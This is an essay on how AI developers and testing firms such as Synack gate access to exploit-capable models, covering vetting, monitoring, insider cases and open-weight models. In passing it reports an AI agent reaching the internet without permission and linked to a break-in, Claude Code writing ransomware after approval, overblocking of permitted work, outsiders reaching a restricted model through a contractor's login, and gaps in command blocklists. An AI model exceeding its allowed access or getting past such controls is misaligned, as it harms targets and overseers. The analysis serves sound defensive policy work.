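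The result of zero violations with safety instructions is encouraging but harder to interpret, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many runs OpenAI graded. If the true rate had stayed at 0.07%, a test of 990 runs would still have shown no violations about half the time, and a test of 5,000 runs only about 3% of the time.

The training also resembled the test, because OpenAI based both on the same incident. The results are good evidence that the model resists that kind of temptation, but weaker evidence that it would resist others, such as a customer's scope document that contradicts itself.

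The model can only follow the scope it receives. If a dishonest tester lists a stranger's server as authorised, a model trained to stay in scope may attack it. Such training helps an honest customer avoid an accident, but it has to work alongside a check on the scope itself.

### A workspace with the model inside

One way to do that is to combine Synack's desktop with the AI developer's controls. The airline's test might then work like this:

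1. The airline confirms the scope directly to whoever runs the workspace, as a list of addresses and permitted methods.
2. The tester opens a virtual desktop that can reach only those addresses and the model.
3. Software compares each command from the model with the scope and holds doubtful ones for a person.
4. The workspace records the conversation and the network traffic together, under the same login.
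5. A single switch disconnects both the model and the target.
6. Files leave the workspace only after a check.

The operator would see both sides of a test on somebody else's network, roughly as OpenAI does on its own systems. If the tester wrongly told the model that a hotel partner's server was in scope, the desktop would block the connection. The model developer would no longer have to judge from a prompt whether the owner had given permission.

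Synack's existing gaps would remain, because the desktop couldn't catch a mistake in the airline's own list or stop a tester from memorising an exploit.

OpenAI already encourages something close to this. Kelly, writing on software vendor Waxell's blog, reports that OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to isolate security work from production systems and the open internet, and to define its scope through permission profiles. That advice suits open-source research well, but it can't apply in full to the airline's test, because the airline is paying somebody to attack a production system on the open internet.

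The design would also make the tools less convenient to use. Researchers look up documentation, download software packages and rely on programs they have customised, and a desktop that can reach only two destinations would block much of this. The operator could supply approved copies, but a researcher who needed an obscure tool on Saturday night might have to wait until Monday. Websites also depend on outside services for payments and logins, so a strict list of permitted addresses could break the site the researcher is supposed to test.

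Holding doubtful commands for approval adds delays. Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 commands in a day and the software can't classify 2% of them. If a person takes five minutes to review each of those 40 commands, the agent waits three hours and twenty minutes. The operator could loosen the rules to save time, but more mistakes would get through. If the model rarely tries to leave its scope, the software can be strict without interrupting legitimate work as often.

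Confidentiality would also need more care, because the workspace would hold the airline's code, the attack traffic and the model's notes in one place. But the airline would know about the records from the start and could decide how long the operator kept them.

These burdens seem justified for a paid test of a live system, because the customer has already agreed to a fixed scope and Synack's researchers already work on managed desktops. The same burdens are harder to justify for a volunteer who wants to examine an open-source library on their own laptop. A lighter workspace might let the volunteer bring in any code and tools, while it blocks connections to outside targets and sends the finished exploit directly to the library's maintainers.

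## Testing the argument for copying Synack

A workspace like that would cost money and annoy the people using it, so a developer would want good reason to believe that Synack's approach works. Written out in full, the argument for copying Synack has five premises:

1. People who pass the checks misuse exploit-capable tools less often than other people would.
2. When one of them does misuse a tool, the misuse leaves a record.
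3. Somebody notices the record and acts on it in time to prevent most of the harm.
4. Access stays with the people the developer admitted.
5. Keeping the tool from everybody else reduces harm.

The conclusion is that a developer can give outside researchers exploit-capable tools at an acceptable risk by copying Synack's vetting and monitoring.

The premises are about reducing harm, but the conclusion is that the remaining harm is small enough. Even if all five premises are true, a developer could lose more from admitting one bad user than it gained from admitting a hundred good ones. The premises also depend on each other. If premise 1 held almost without exception, slow reviewers wouldn't matter much. If premise 4 is false, the person using the tool may be someone the developer never checked.

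Premise 1 is plausible, but nobody has measured it. People who have given their legal names and have careers to lose will mostly behave, but no check can reveal intent, and a hard skills test can raise the share of malicious people in a pool. Premise 2 is true of whatever passes through the gateway or the model, but not of an exploit that somebody rebuilds from memory on another computer.

### What Synack's record proves

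Synack has run a pool of vetted hackers since 2013, so its history ought to be the best evidence for premises 1 and 3. Synack says its community team monitors members' online behaviour and removes people "immediately when required", but it doesn't give the number of removals or a misuse rate with that statement. The term "online behaviour" is also vague, since it could mean attacking the wrong server or being rude in a chat channel.

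The number of researchers Synack removes would be hard to interpret alone. Twenty removals a year might mean that Synack admits too many bad people, or that it is good at catching the few it admits. A customer would also need to know why the researchers were removed and how Synack found out.

If the public has never heard of a Synack researcher stealing from a customer, that is weak evidence of honesty, because the public learns of a case only if someone detects it and someone then discloses it. To use invented numbers, suppose one in 500 researchers misuses their access each year, in a pool of 1,500. Suppose also that Synack detects a third of these cases and that a tenth of the detected cases reach the news. There would be three cases a year, but the public would hear of one per decade on average, and the chance of hearing of none in a decade would be about 37%.

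If the researchers were ten times more honest, the chance of hearing of no misuse in a decade would be about 90%. That is only about two and a half times the chance with the less honest pool, in which about 30 cases of misuse would have occurred over the same period.

Synack also cites its FedRAMP Moderate status. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services before its agencies use them. Moderate has traditionally been the middle of three levels, for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic damage. An independent assessor tests the service against a long list of controls, including rules on who can log in, how the company encrypts data, whether it keeps and reviews audit logs, how it screens personnel and how it responds to a break-in.

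This assessment is useful outside evidence, mainly for premise 2, because a company that has been through it probably keeps logs and protects them from tampering. It is much weaker evidence about the researchers, because an assessor can confirm that a company carries out the screening its policy requires but doesn't estimate how many dishonest applicants get through.

The assessment also covers only a defined set of systems. It probably doesn't cover a freelancer's own laptop, and a customer relying on LaunchPoint should ask Synack whether the assessment covers it.

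Synack names the US Army, the Air Force and the Internal Revenue Service as clients. These agencies presumably ask hard questions before they sign and may have seen figures that the public hasn't. Their decision to hire Synack is mildly encouraging, but outsiders can't infer the figures from it.

### Insiders at other security companies

Without a misuse rate from Synack, the next best evidence is cases where trusted people elsewhere in the security business abused their positions. These cases give some idea of which safeguards fail and how long the failures last. But we can't calculate a misuse rate from them either, because they include only people who got caught and leave out the colleagues who behaved.

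Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Uren (2025). From about 2022 to 2025, he used his access to his employer's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components. The company had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*.

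Williams sold the components to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. He signed contracts that included further payments for follow-on support. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The thefts had cost his employer $35 million.

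Williams, a former intelligence employee in charge of such a business, had almost certainly passed stricter checks than a Synack freelancer, and he had a great deal to lose. Vetting and a good job didn't deter him, though one case doesn't refute the idea that they deter most people.

The next case involves people whose job was to help hacking victims. The Record reported that Ryan Goldberg worked for Sygnia, an incident-response firm, and Kevin Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for DigitalMint. Between April and December 2023, they and a third man, Angelo Martino, carried out their own ransomware attacks using ALPHV BlackCat, a ready-made kit whose operators took 20% of each ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million. A judge gave Goldberg and Martin four years each, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware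 Sentenced*.

In a second scheme, Martino negotiated on behalf of five victims while telling the attackers the victims' bargaining positions and how much their insurance would pay, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty*. He needed those facts to do his job, so if his employer had logged every file he opened, the log would have looked like a diligent negotiator's.

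HackerOne's case is the closest to Synack's business. In 2022 an employee who assessed incoming reports took flaws that outside hackers had found and reported them privately to the affected customers to collect bounties. According to TechTarget, the employee used the alias "rzlr" and contacted seven customers.

On June 22 one of those customers told HackerOne about a suspicious report. Hackers often find the same flaw independently, but the customer doubted that this was a coincidence. HackerOne's access logs pointed to a single employee, Security Affairs reported. The employee had access from April 4 to June 23, according to The Stack.

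| Case | What failed | What worked | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Trust in a senior manager, and whatever limits the company put on copying | A criminal investigation; the Justice Department's announcements don't explain what prompted it | About three years of thefts |
| Goldberg and Martin | Their employers' trust in them | An FBI investigation, which tracked Goldberg through ten countries | About 29 months from the first attacks to the first arrest |
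| Martino's leaks | Client confidentiality | The FBI's investigation | Three years from the first leak to a guilty plea |
| HackerOne employee | Limits on what staff did with reports | A suspicious customer, then access logs | Up to 79 days until the customer's tip, then about one day |

The times for the criminal cases are upper limits, because investigators may have had a suspect long before they arrested or charged anyone. But the table as a whole probably makes detection look faster than it is, because it can't include thefts that nobody noticed.

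None of these people was a freelancer testing through a gateway. Synack's desktops might have made Williams's copying harder, and its smaller grants of access would have given him less to take. But these employers missed what their staff were doing, even though an employer sees its staff far more often than Synack sees someone who logs in for a few hours a week.

### Acting in time

HackerOne had useful logs for 11 weeks before anybody used them to find the employee, because nobody realised there was something to look for until the customer complained. The company then found the employee in about a day.

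This is a problem for premise 3, because misuse is hard to catch in routine review when someone's normal work looks suspicious. The employee's job was to read flaw reports, just as a penetration tester's is to write exploits. Early signs can also fail to reach the right people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that staff saw an agent reaching the internet without permission in late May, but that the company began the investigation that tied its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only after an alert on July 19. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in three days earlier.

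The speed of response needed depends on the misuse. Somebody has to intervene within minutes if a researcher is downloading a customer's database, but late action still helps against an insider who steals repeatedly. Williams took eight components in about three years, or one every four or five months if he spaced them evenly. At that rate, the company would have lost only two or three components if it had caught him after a year.

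A stolen exploit keeps working even after the thief is imprisoned, until somebody fixes the flaw. An AI developer has an advantage here, because if it has kept the conversation, it also has the exploit, or at least most of the steps, and can tell the software's maker what to repair. Synack can do the same if its recordings are readable and the researcher did the work on Synack's systems.

But the developer must have kept the conversation long enough. Axios reported in August that Anthropic kept business customers' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data for 30 days. If HackerOne had deleted its logs after 30 days, the logs it had on June 22 would have gone back only to May 23, leaving out the employee's first seven weeks.

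The HackerOne customer also knew whom to call, but a hospital that finds a strange exploit on its server wouldn't know which company's model wrote it, if any did. Developers could give victims a common place to send such code, and search their own records for accounts that had produced something similar. That would supply the outside tip that HackerOne was lucky to get, though only after the first victim had been harmed.

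Premise 3 is also the easiest of the five to test directly. A developer could pay a few trusted people to break the rules in agreed ways, without warning the reviewers, and time the response. For example, one might ask for an exploit against a company that hasn't given permission, and another might lend out their login.

If reviewers caught all 20 of 20 staged violations, the developer could be fairly confident that they catch at least 86% of violations like those. If their true rate were 86%, they would catch all 20 only about 5% of the time. A careful thief would be harder to catch than someone staging a violation, so the rate for real thefts would be lower, but the test would still be better evidence than a statement that monitoring exists. Synack could run the same test and publish the result.

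### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Premise 4 failed for Mythos Preview. A handful of people in a private Discord chat got into the model on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report described by Fortune (2026). They used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. By the time Bloomberg published it on April 21, the group had apparently been using the model for two weeks.

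Anthropic said it was investigating. The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access had extended beyond the contractor's environment or affected its core systems. That was reassuring about Anthropic's other confidential information, but the group didn't need to go beyond the contractor's environment to use the model.

Anthropic had relied on such environments for protection. A California state bulletin, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), described Project Glasswing as confining the model to partners' and vendors' systems that strictly limited who could log in, but the group got in through a vendor.

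If the source was right, these people were curious and did no damage. But Anthropic hadn't vetted any of them to use the model, except perhaps the contractor's employee, so it had no reason to expect them to be harmless.

Some of the two developers' current controls would have made this harder. OpenAI's address list for GPT-6 Cyber would block a friend at home, unless the friend connected through an approved office. A physical security key wouldn't stop an employee who is willing to sign in for friends. Anthropic's upper tiers now require devices that the organisation controls, which helps if the organisation checks what runs on them. Those rules cover customers who apply for access. Contractors hired to evaluate a model get access separately and need controls at least as strict.

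People also share access for money. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes a network of resellers who illegally sell access to top American models in China. These aren't necessarily the restricted security models, but people who already buy access to the ordinary versions would presumably pay well for the restricted ones.

One resold account could undo much of the benefit of vetting. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer admits 1,000 people, one of whom will misuse the model. Another sells their login to a reseller with 200 customers, one in 20 of whom is a criminal. The resale adds ten misusers to the original one. Two hundred people sharing an account would be easier to spot than five friends doing so, since the account would be busy at all hours, but a cautious reseller would spread its customers over several accounts.

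Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence. It describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model.

That is only weak evidence that restrictions work. Anthropic chose the most notable cases rather than a representative sample, and it could choose only from those it had detected. Mythos Preview also wasn't announced until April, and few people had permission to use it, so there was less opportunity for misuse.

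The exception was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. This complicates premise 4 because some of the model's ability can end up elsewhere even if only the approved user logs in, so a developer that checks only who is signing in would miss the leak.

### Open-weight models

Even if every account stayed with its owner, attackers could turn to other tools. The BlackCat attackers rented theirs for a fifth of the proceeds. Open-weight models are a more serious problem for premise 5. People run and alter them on their own machines, so the developers have no accounts to close or conversations to review.

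Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to reduce the danger before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | 33.3% |
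| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved nearly 2.5 times as many tasks as K3 had three months earlier, and anyone who finds it too limited can try DeepSeek's model.

Attackers therefore have a capable exploit-writing model whatever Anthropic and OpenAI do. The two companies can only keep them from getting a better one, so premise 5 depends on how much better the restricted models are and how long they stay better.

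Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models. In July, the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI found a large gap between those models and the older K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports joint tests on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The leading closed models got as far as running arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did.

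The testers also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack took 32 steps. K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the leading American models completed 28.5. K3 still finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The network had no defenders, so this result applies more to small, badly protected companies than to banks.

The gap between open-weight and frontier models seems to be shrinking. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI matched models of similar ability and compared their release dates. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On long network attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.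 AISI considers the network-attack result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security lab Irregular, reports a similar finding on a different benchmark, CyScenarioBench. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it early in 2026, and K3 had reached the same threshold by the summer.

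Open models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who has to wait five months for an ability may then be able to use it on about 45 times as many targets for the same money, at least for easier jobs.

### What a few months' delay is worth

The reply is that if defenders get a strong model several months before attackers do, they can use the delay to find and fix the flaws first. AISI makes this point itself, describing the delay as a short window to prepare.

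The reply is right in principle, but the value of the window depends on how fast people repair things. Suppose defenders find a batch of flaws on the day they get access and fix a constant share of the remaining ones each month. If the share is *r*, a fraction (1 − *r*)ⁿ is still open after *n* months. With two invented repair rates, the results are:

| Share fixed each month | Still open after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
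|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 48% | 35% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% | 3% |

At the slower rate, a four-month lead leaves two-thirds of the flaws for attackers to find. Tripling the repair rate helps more than extending the lead from four months to ten. A developer that wants its restrictions to matter should therefore put substantial effort into repairs.

Todd cited a count of Anthropic's disclosure ledger in which only about 7% of the findings were marked as fixed, though the ledger may be incomplete. Fixes also have to reach people's computers, and publishing them can help attackers, as Mythos Preview's attacks on already-fixed Windows flaws showed.

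Defenders also need access to the model during the delay. If a developer admits so few of them that most software goes unexamined, attackers will find the same flaws a few months later, and the restriction will have gained very little. Premise 5 therefore supports keeping attackers out and letting many defenders in quickly, and stricter checks make it harder to do both.

The benefit of withholding a particular model also lasts only until open models match it. If they trail by AISI's estimate of four to seven months, they would match Mythos Preview, announced in April, between August and November 2026. They would match GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched in November, between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its estimate is not a prediction of whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made, so they could catch up later.

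Anthropic and OpenAI could plan for this by testing each new open model against the ones they restrict, and loosening a tier's access requirements when an open model catches up. Otherwise, by mid-2027 they may be asking applicants for test reports and client references before giving them capabilities that criminals can get by downloading an open model.

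## Freelancers, scale and who should run the gate

Freelancers would gain the most from looser requirements. Synack's researchers are independent contractors, but Anthropic's Red Team Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Red, the tiers that allow exploit development, accept only organisations. A developer that kept this rule could copy Synack's checks and recordings and still shut out the kind of people Synack recruits. How much that matters depends on what a crowd of freelancers can add to a model that already hacks well.

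### What a crowd adds to a model

Synack's *Autonomy Was Never the Goal* (2026) argues that AI makes expert testers more valuable. Synack published the essay on the day it announced a merger with NetSPI, another testing company, so it was defending a large investment in human testers. The argument rests partly on a Fudan University benchmark in which the best of six AI systems solved 16.1% of the web attack tasks alone and 33.0% after researchers gave it concrete hints.

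*NSA official turned founder* (Kaplan, 2026) goes too far in concluding that the system was limited by a lack of direction rather than by its own ability. Even with hints, it failed two-thirds of the tasks. Whoever wrote the hints presumably knew where the flaws were, but a freelancer facing a new target doesn't. The systems in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and both developers have since released stronger models.

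The essay has better evidence from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, whose researchers tested six AI agents and ten professional testers on a live network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent beat nine of the ten people. But most of the flaws were each found by only one or two of the human testers, so a customer who hired only one tester would have missed many of them.

That is an argument for having many testers, though not necessarily 1,500. Suppose each tester independently has a 2% chance, an invented figure, of finding a particular obscure flaw. Ten testers would find it about 18% of the time, and the 63 on Synack's sample test about 72%. Another 12 testers would raise that only to 78%. Synack needs the full pool mainly to staff many different tests with people who have the right skills.

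### Fitting 1,500 freelancers into 75 seats

Synack has CREST accreditation, so it could probably supply the evidence Anthropic wants from a testing firm. The cap on users is a bigger problem. Red Team Access allows 75 users, and in Claude Console every administrator of the organisation counts as one. Five administrators would leave 70 seats, enough for fewer than 5% of Synack's researchers.

Those 70 could still do a fair amount of work. Synack's *GA of Sara AI Pentesting* (2026) reports a total of nearly 10 million hours of expert testing, or roughly 770,000 a year since 2013. Seventy people working 2,000 hours a year would supply 140,000 hours, a little under a fifth of that yearly average. But most members work only a few hours a week, so Synack would have to choose its few full-time hackers, and the group would look more like an ordinary testing firm than a crowd.

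Synack might instead rotate the seats. Anthropic lets an organisation add only people from the team named in its application, but Synack could try naming the whole Synack Red Team and giving seats to whoever is working on the current test. The sample test's 63 researchers would fit within the available seats.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it would accept this, and it has a good reason to refuse. The cap would limit how many people used the model at once, but after 22 rotations of 70 people, the whole pool would have had a turn, and any of them could have kept an exploit.

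Synack could meet some of the other rules easily:

| Anthropic's rule for Red Team Access | Could Synack meet it for freelancers? |
|---|---|
| Accounts on the organisation's own domain | Yes, by issuing addresses |
| Background checks | Yes, it already arranges them |
| Outbound network controls | Probably, on its managed desktops |
| Devices the organisation controls | Perhaps; Synack controls the virtual desktop but not the laptop used to view it |
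| Staff do the work for clients | Unclear, because freelancers aren't employees |

The device rule is the hardest to interpret. If malware has infected a freelancer's laptop, an intruder may be able to watch the virtual desktop and type commands into it, so a strict reviewer could refuse to count the desktop as a controlled device. Synack could send company laptops to 70 people without much trouble, but sending and managing 1,500 in more than 80 countries would be a serious expense.

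A freelancer could also set up a company and apply through it. On paper, a recent CVE credit in the company's own name is enough, whatever its size. Without that or another accepted credential, the company needs two certified testers, which rules out a one-person business. Even an approved one-person company might have trouble on a Synack test, because its owner would work on a desktop that Synack controls.

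NetSPI's employees would fit the rules more easily, because they are plainly staff and their employer can give them laptops. But 75 seats would cover only about one in five of its 350-plus in-house testers. The merger closed on October 5, 2026, but NetSPI describes its testers and Synack's freelancers as "two different delivery models rather than one larger pool", and Synack says each company still has its own platform and agreements.

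OpenAI publishes no seat limit for Daybreak Red, so a large team may have less trouble there. But it restricts access to approved internal users and doesn't explain whether contractors count.

### Selling work done with a restricted model

The developers also have to decide what counts as passing their models on. Anthropic's basic approval covers independent bug bounty research, but not research for a client. Synack's freelancers are paid per finding, as bounty hunters are, but Synack sells their work to a customer, so a freelancer with individual Defense Access can't safely assume that it covers a Synack test.

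Anthropic allows firms to serve clients in two ways. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model. In a "constrained product", customers use software built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Constrained products can currently use only Defense Access, and data retention must be on. Anthropic doesn't yet take applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Each service or product needs its own approval, and a firm that serves customers without one can lose its place in the programme.

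OpenAI's standard Daybreak terms are stricter and forbid members to resell access, relay requests for outsiders or build Daybreak into something customers use. The exception is its partner programme. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved partners can use the Blue or Red tier in products, managed services and customer engagements, but access to the model stays with the partner. The partner agrees the limits of each engagement with the customer and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them.

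A conventional testing firm fits this well. SpecterOps (2026) says its researchers had trusted access from April, and in June it joined the partner programme to use the models in its work for customers. It is unclear from OpenAI's announcement whether "the partner" includes freelancers the partner has vetted, so Synack would have to ask.

Synack could avoid the question by having a few employees operate the model while freelancers suggest where to look. This would keep some of the benefit of human guidance without giving 1,500 freelancers logins. But an employee who typed in whatever a freelancer asked for would be passing on access, so the operators would need the skill and authority to refuse. With 70 operators, each would serve about 21 freelancers.

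### Synack's own AI agent

There is no public sign that Synack belongs to either developer's programme. SecurityBrief UK listed the 28 initial members of OpenAI's partner programme, and neither Synack nor NetSPI was among them. OpenAI named neither company in its August announcement, though it may not have named every partner.

Synack doesn't claim in its own statements to be a member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The "Glasswing-Readiness Assessment" that Synack (2026) launched in April looks for weaknesses before attackers get similar AI, and its name doesn't mean that the company had joined the project. Later that month, *What GigaOm and Synack Got Right About AI Pentesting* (Nordvedt, 2026), a post on Synack's blog, discussed Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber without saying that Synack used them. Synack would have a strong marketing reason to announce such access, so its silence is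 modest evidence that it had none.

Synack sells its own AI agent, Sara, which went on general sale in May 2026. Synack's *Sara Pentest* describes a team of specialised agents. Some map the target and plan attacks, others carry out exploits, and another retests each result. Synack's experts check the findings before the customer sees them. A test takes two or three days and covers only websites and servers reachable from the internet. In one customer example, it cost about a quarter as much as a human-led test.

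The data sheet doesn't name the model Sara runs on. In its listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace, Synack says it trained Sara on 13 years of its own vulnerability data, but this could mean adapting another company's model.

Synack describes tighter limits for Sara than for its human researchers. Russell (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise-Grade Guardrails For Your Agentic AI Pentesting Solution*, writes that the platform:

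- keeps the agent within approved addresses and applications
- blocks password guessing and attempts to knock a service offline
- stops the agent from exploring further once it has proved a flaw
- checks commands against a list of destructive patterns before they run.

For people using LaunchPoint, by contrast, Synack mostly advertises recording and doesn't claim to check each command in advance.

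A list of patterns can catch only the commands somebody thought to include. Synack gives DROP and DELETE as examples from SQL, the language many databases use. But TRUNCATE also empties a table, without using either word. Synack may well block TRUNCATE too, since it gives only examples, but a customer would be wise to ask for the full list and try to get around it on a test system.

Russell also says the platform blocks attempts to upload client-related content to third-party systems. That block would be hard to reconcile with using a model on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers, because the target's replies would have to be sent to the model. Synack would have to make an exception for the developer and tell its customers. It would face the same problem if a freelancer pasted a customer's source code into a personal Claude account.

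### Comparing the gatekeepers

The AI developer, a testing company and the researcher's employer could each run the gate, and each has different information and powers:

| | AI developer | Testing company such as Synack | Researcher's employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the person | Checks an individual's ID; for an organisation, mainly checks the business | Checks identity and background, and sees past tests | Usually knows them best, through daily work |
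| Sees the work | Prompts and outputs | Traffic and activity on its own desktops | Whatever it records on its devices and network |
| Can revoke access | To the model | To its desktops and gateway | To company accounts, devices and the job itself |
| Answers to the target's owner | Usually has no contract | Has a contract with the owner | Owns the target in an in-house test; otherwise depends on the contract |

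Suppose an AI agent is testing the airline's booking site at two in the morning and starts attacking a hotel partner. The developer could stop the model at once, but may not know that the hotel is out of scope. Synack knows the agreed scope and could cut the connection, though it would also have to explain the attack to the airline. The tester's employer could discipline the tester on Monday, but may not notice the attack before then unless it has set up its own alerts.

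The testing company seems the best choice to run the gate for a paid test on somebody else's live system, because it knows both the tester and the target, and the system's owner can hold it to a contract. The AI developer should keep the power to suspend the whole company's access, because a testing company may not notice or admit its own failures.

When a bank's own red team tests its systems, the bank is a better gatekeeper than an outside company. The bank owns the systems, knows the staff and will suffer the damage if it supervises them badly, so an outsider would add expense for less benefit. An independent researcher studying open-source code has no employer or client, so the AI developer may be the only possible gatekeeper.

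In *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, Ticong (2026) advises companies that serve clients to specify in their contracts which systems they may test and who can authorise advanced actions, and to keep enough records to review what the model did. Ticong also warns providers without offensive-security specialists against treating Daybreak Red as a shortcut into penetration testing.

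Testing companies have commercial interests that could distort their decisions. They earn money from tests, which gives them a reason to approve many researchers. They also compete with each other, and Synack refuses applications from staff and contractors of rival bug-bounty companies. That is understandable for its own pool, but if Synack decided who could use the best AI tools, a capable HackerOne contractor might lose access for reasons unrelated to safety. Developers could reduce this problem by approving several competing companies against the same published standard.

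### What access costs an honest researcher

Each gatekeeper adds paperwork and delay. Anthropic publishes these targets:

| Application | Target for a decision |
|---|---|
| Defense Access | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Two weeks, though high demand is making reviews slower |
| Managed service or constrained product | About one week |
| Specialized Access | No target |

A testing firm has to get its own approval before it can apply to serve clients, so the two reviews take about three weeks at best. A 14-day test would be over by then. Using Mythos through a cloud provider adds about five business days after the first approval, though these may overlap with the second review. An established firm can plan around the delay, and an applicant that already qualifies for Defense Access can use that while waiting. The delay is worse for a new firm whose first client has just had a break-in.

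Both developers warn that their safeguards may still block permitted work after approval. In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI invites members to report unexpected blocks but tells them not to send exploit targets or confidential third-party data unless it asks for them. This is sensible, but support staff may then have to judge whether an attack was legitimate without knowing what the tester was attacking.

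Individuals face their own expenses and requirements. Besides the paid plan and physical security key, OpenAI requires a second secure way to sign in. It currently rejects two models of TrustKey security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers the health of the applicant's device. Anthropic's Defense Access also requires a paid plan, and Pro subscribers must buy usage credits to use Mythos models.

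A member who loses their OpenAI keys can use a saved recovery key to regain access, but the process includes a 48-hour wait. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. This is harsh but defensible, because a thief could persuade a support agent to let them in.

OpenAI's handling of refusals is harder to defend. Support can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Secrecy makes it harder for criminals to adjust their applications, but an honest applicant with a misspelled name on a document may never learn what went wrong. OpenAI also removed access from some individual Blue members because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

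Location and age rules keep out some capable researchers. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region. Synack also excludes people by location, though it publishes examples of the locations it excludes. OpenAI's minimum age of 18 would have kept out Sayaan Alam, whom Synack admitted as a teenager.

### Researchers' complaints and the developers' replies

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a blog post by a security tester, describes Anthropic's programme as both too strict and too lax. In April, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, blocked a request for help with new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers do things such as save a version of their code. The tester applied for verification and was approved a few days later, with a warning that writing ransomware was still prohibited.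 Claude Code then wrote it anyway. The tester called the controls "more of a suggestion" than a hard security barrier.

This is one person's experience, and Anthropic has since replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers. But the complaint about overblocking still applies, because Anthropic tells approved users to expect some refusals of permitted work.

The post also compares the programme to the checks banks must run on their customers. Banks confirm customers' identities, learn what their normal activity looks like and examine riskier customers more closely. The comparison is a good one, and it suggests an option that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't taken. They generally close their exploit-development tiers to individuals, whereas a bank can accept a high-risk individual and watch the account closely.

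Synack's broader complaint in its essay is that defenders get advanced AI "gated, monitored, identity-verified, rate-limited and expensive", while attackers can download something almost as good for free. The objection is odd because Synack's own business is vetting and monitoring hackers, but the company is right that these burdens fall mostly on honest people.

In a recent example from Kaplan, an attacker stole personal data on about 68,000 people from seven financial institutions in South Korea, starting in late September. The security company CrowdStrike traced the campaign to ARTEX, an open-source hacking agent that the attacker ran alongside Claude Code. Kaplan doesn't mention any restricted model, so stricter checks for Red Team Access probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. Claude Code depends on Anthropic's models, so Anthropic may have had an account to investigate and close,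 but nobody can cut off a copy of ARTEX running an open-weight model in that way.

The developers can reply that access has become much broader. Only about 40 organisations had Mythos in May, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but individuals can now apply to use Mythos models through Defense Access. OpenAI's programme included hundreds of organisations and thousands of individual defenders by May, according to Evolve Security.

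Both developers also subsidise defensive work. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. It also offers a scanning product that uses Mythos 5 to find flaws and suggest repairs, but customers cannot prompt the model. Volunteer maintainers may benefit from these programmes without applying for anything.

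These are good answers for researchers who mostly review code and repair flaws, but they don't help much with exploits. In OpenAI's August test, Blue access barely changed how often the general model completed advanced requests. A freelancer who needs a working exploit to convince a sceptical software maker still has to join an approved organisation, write the exploit by hand or use an open-weight model that neither developer can monitor.
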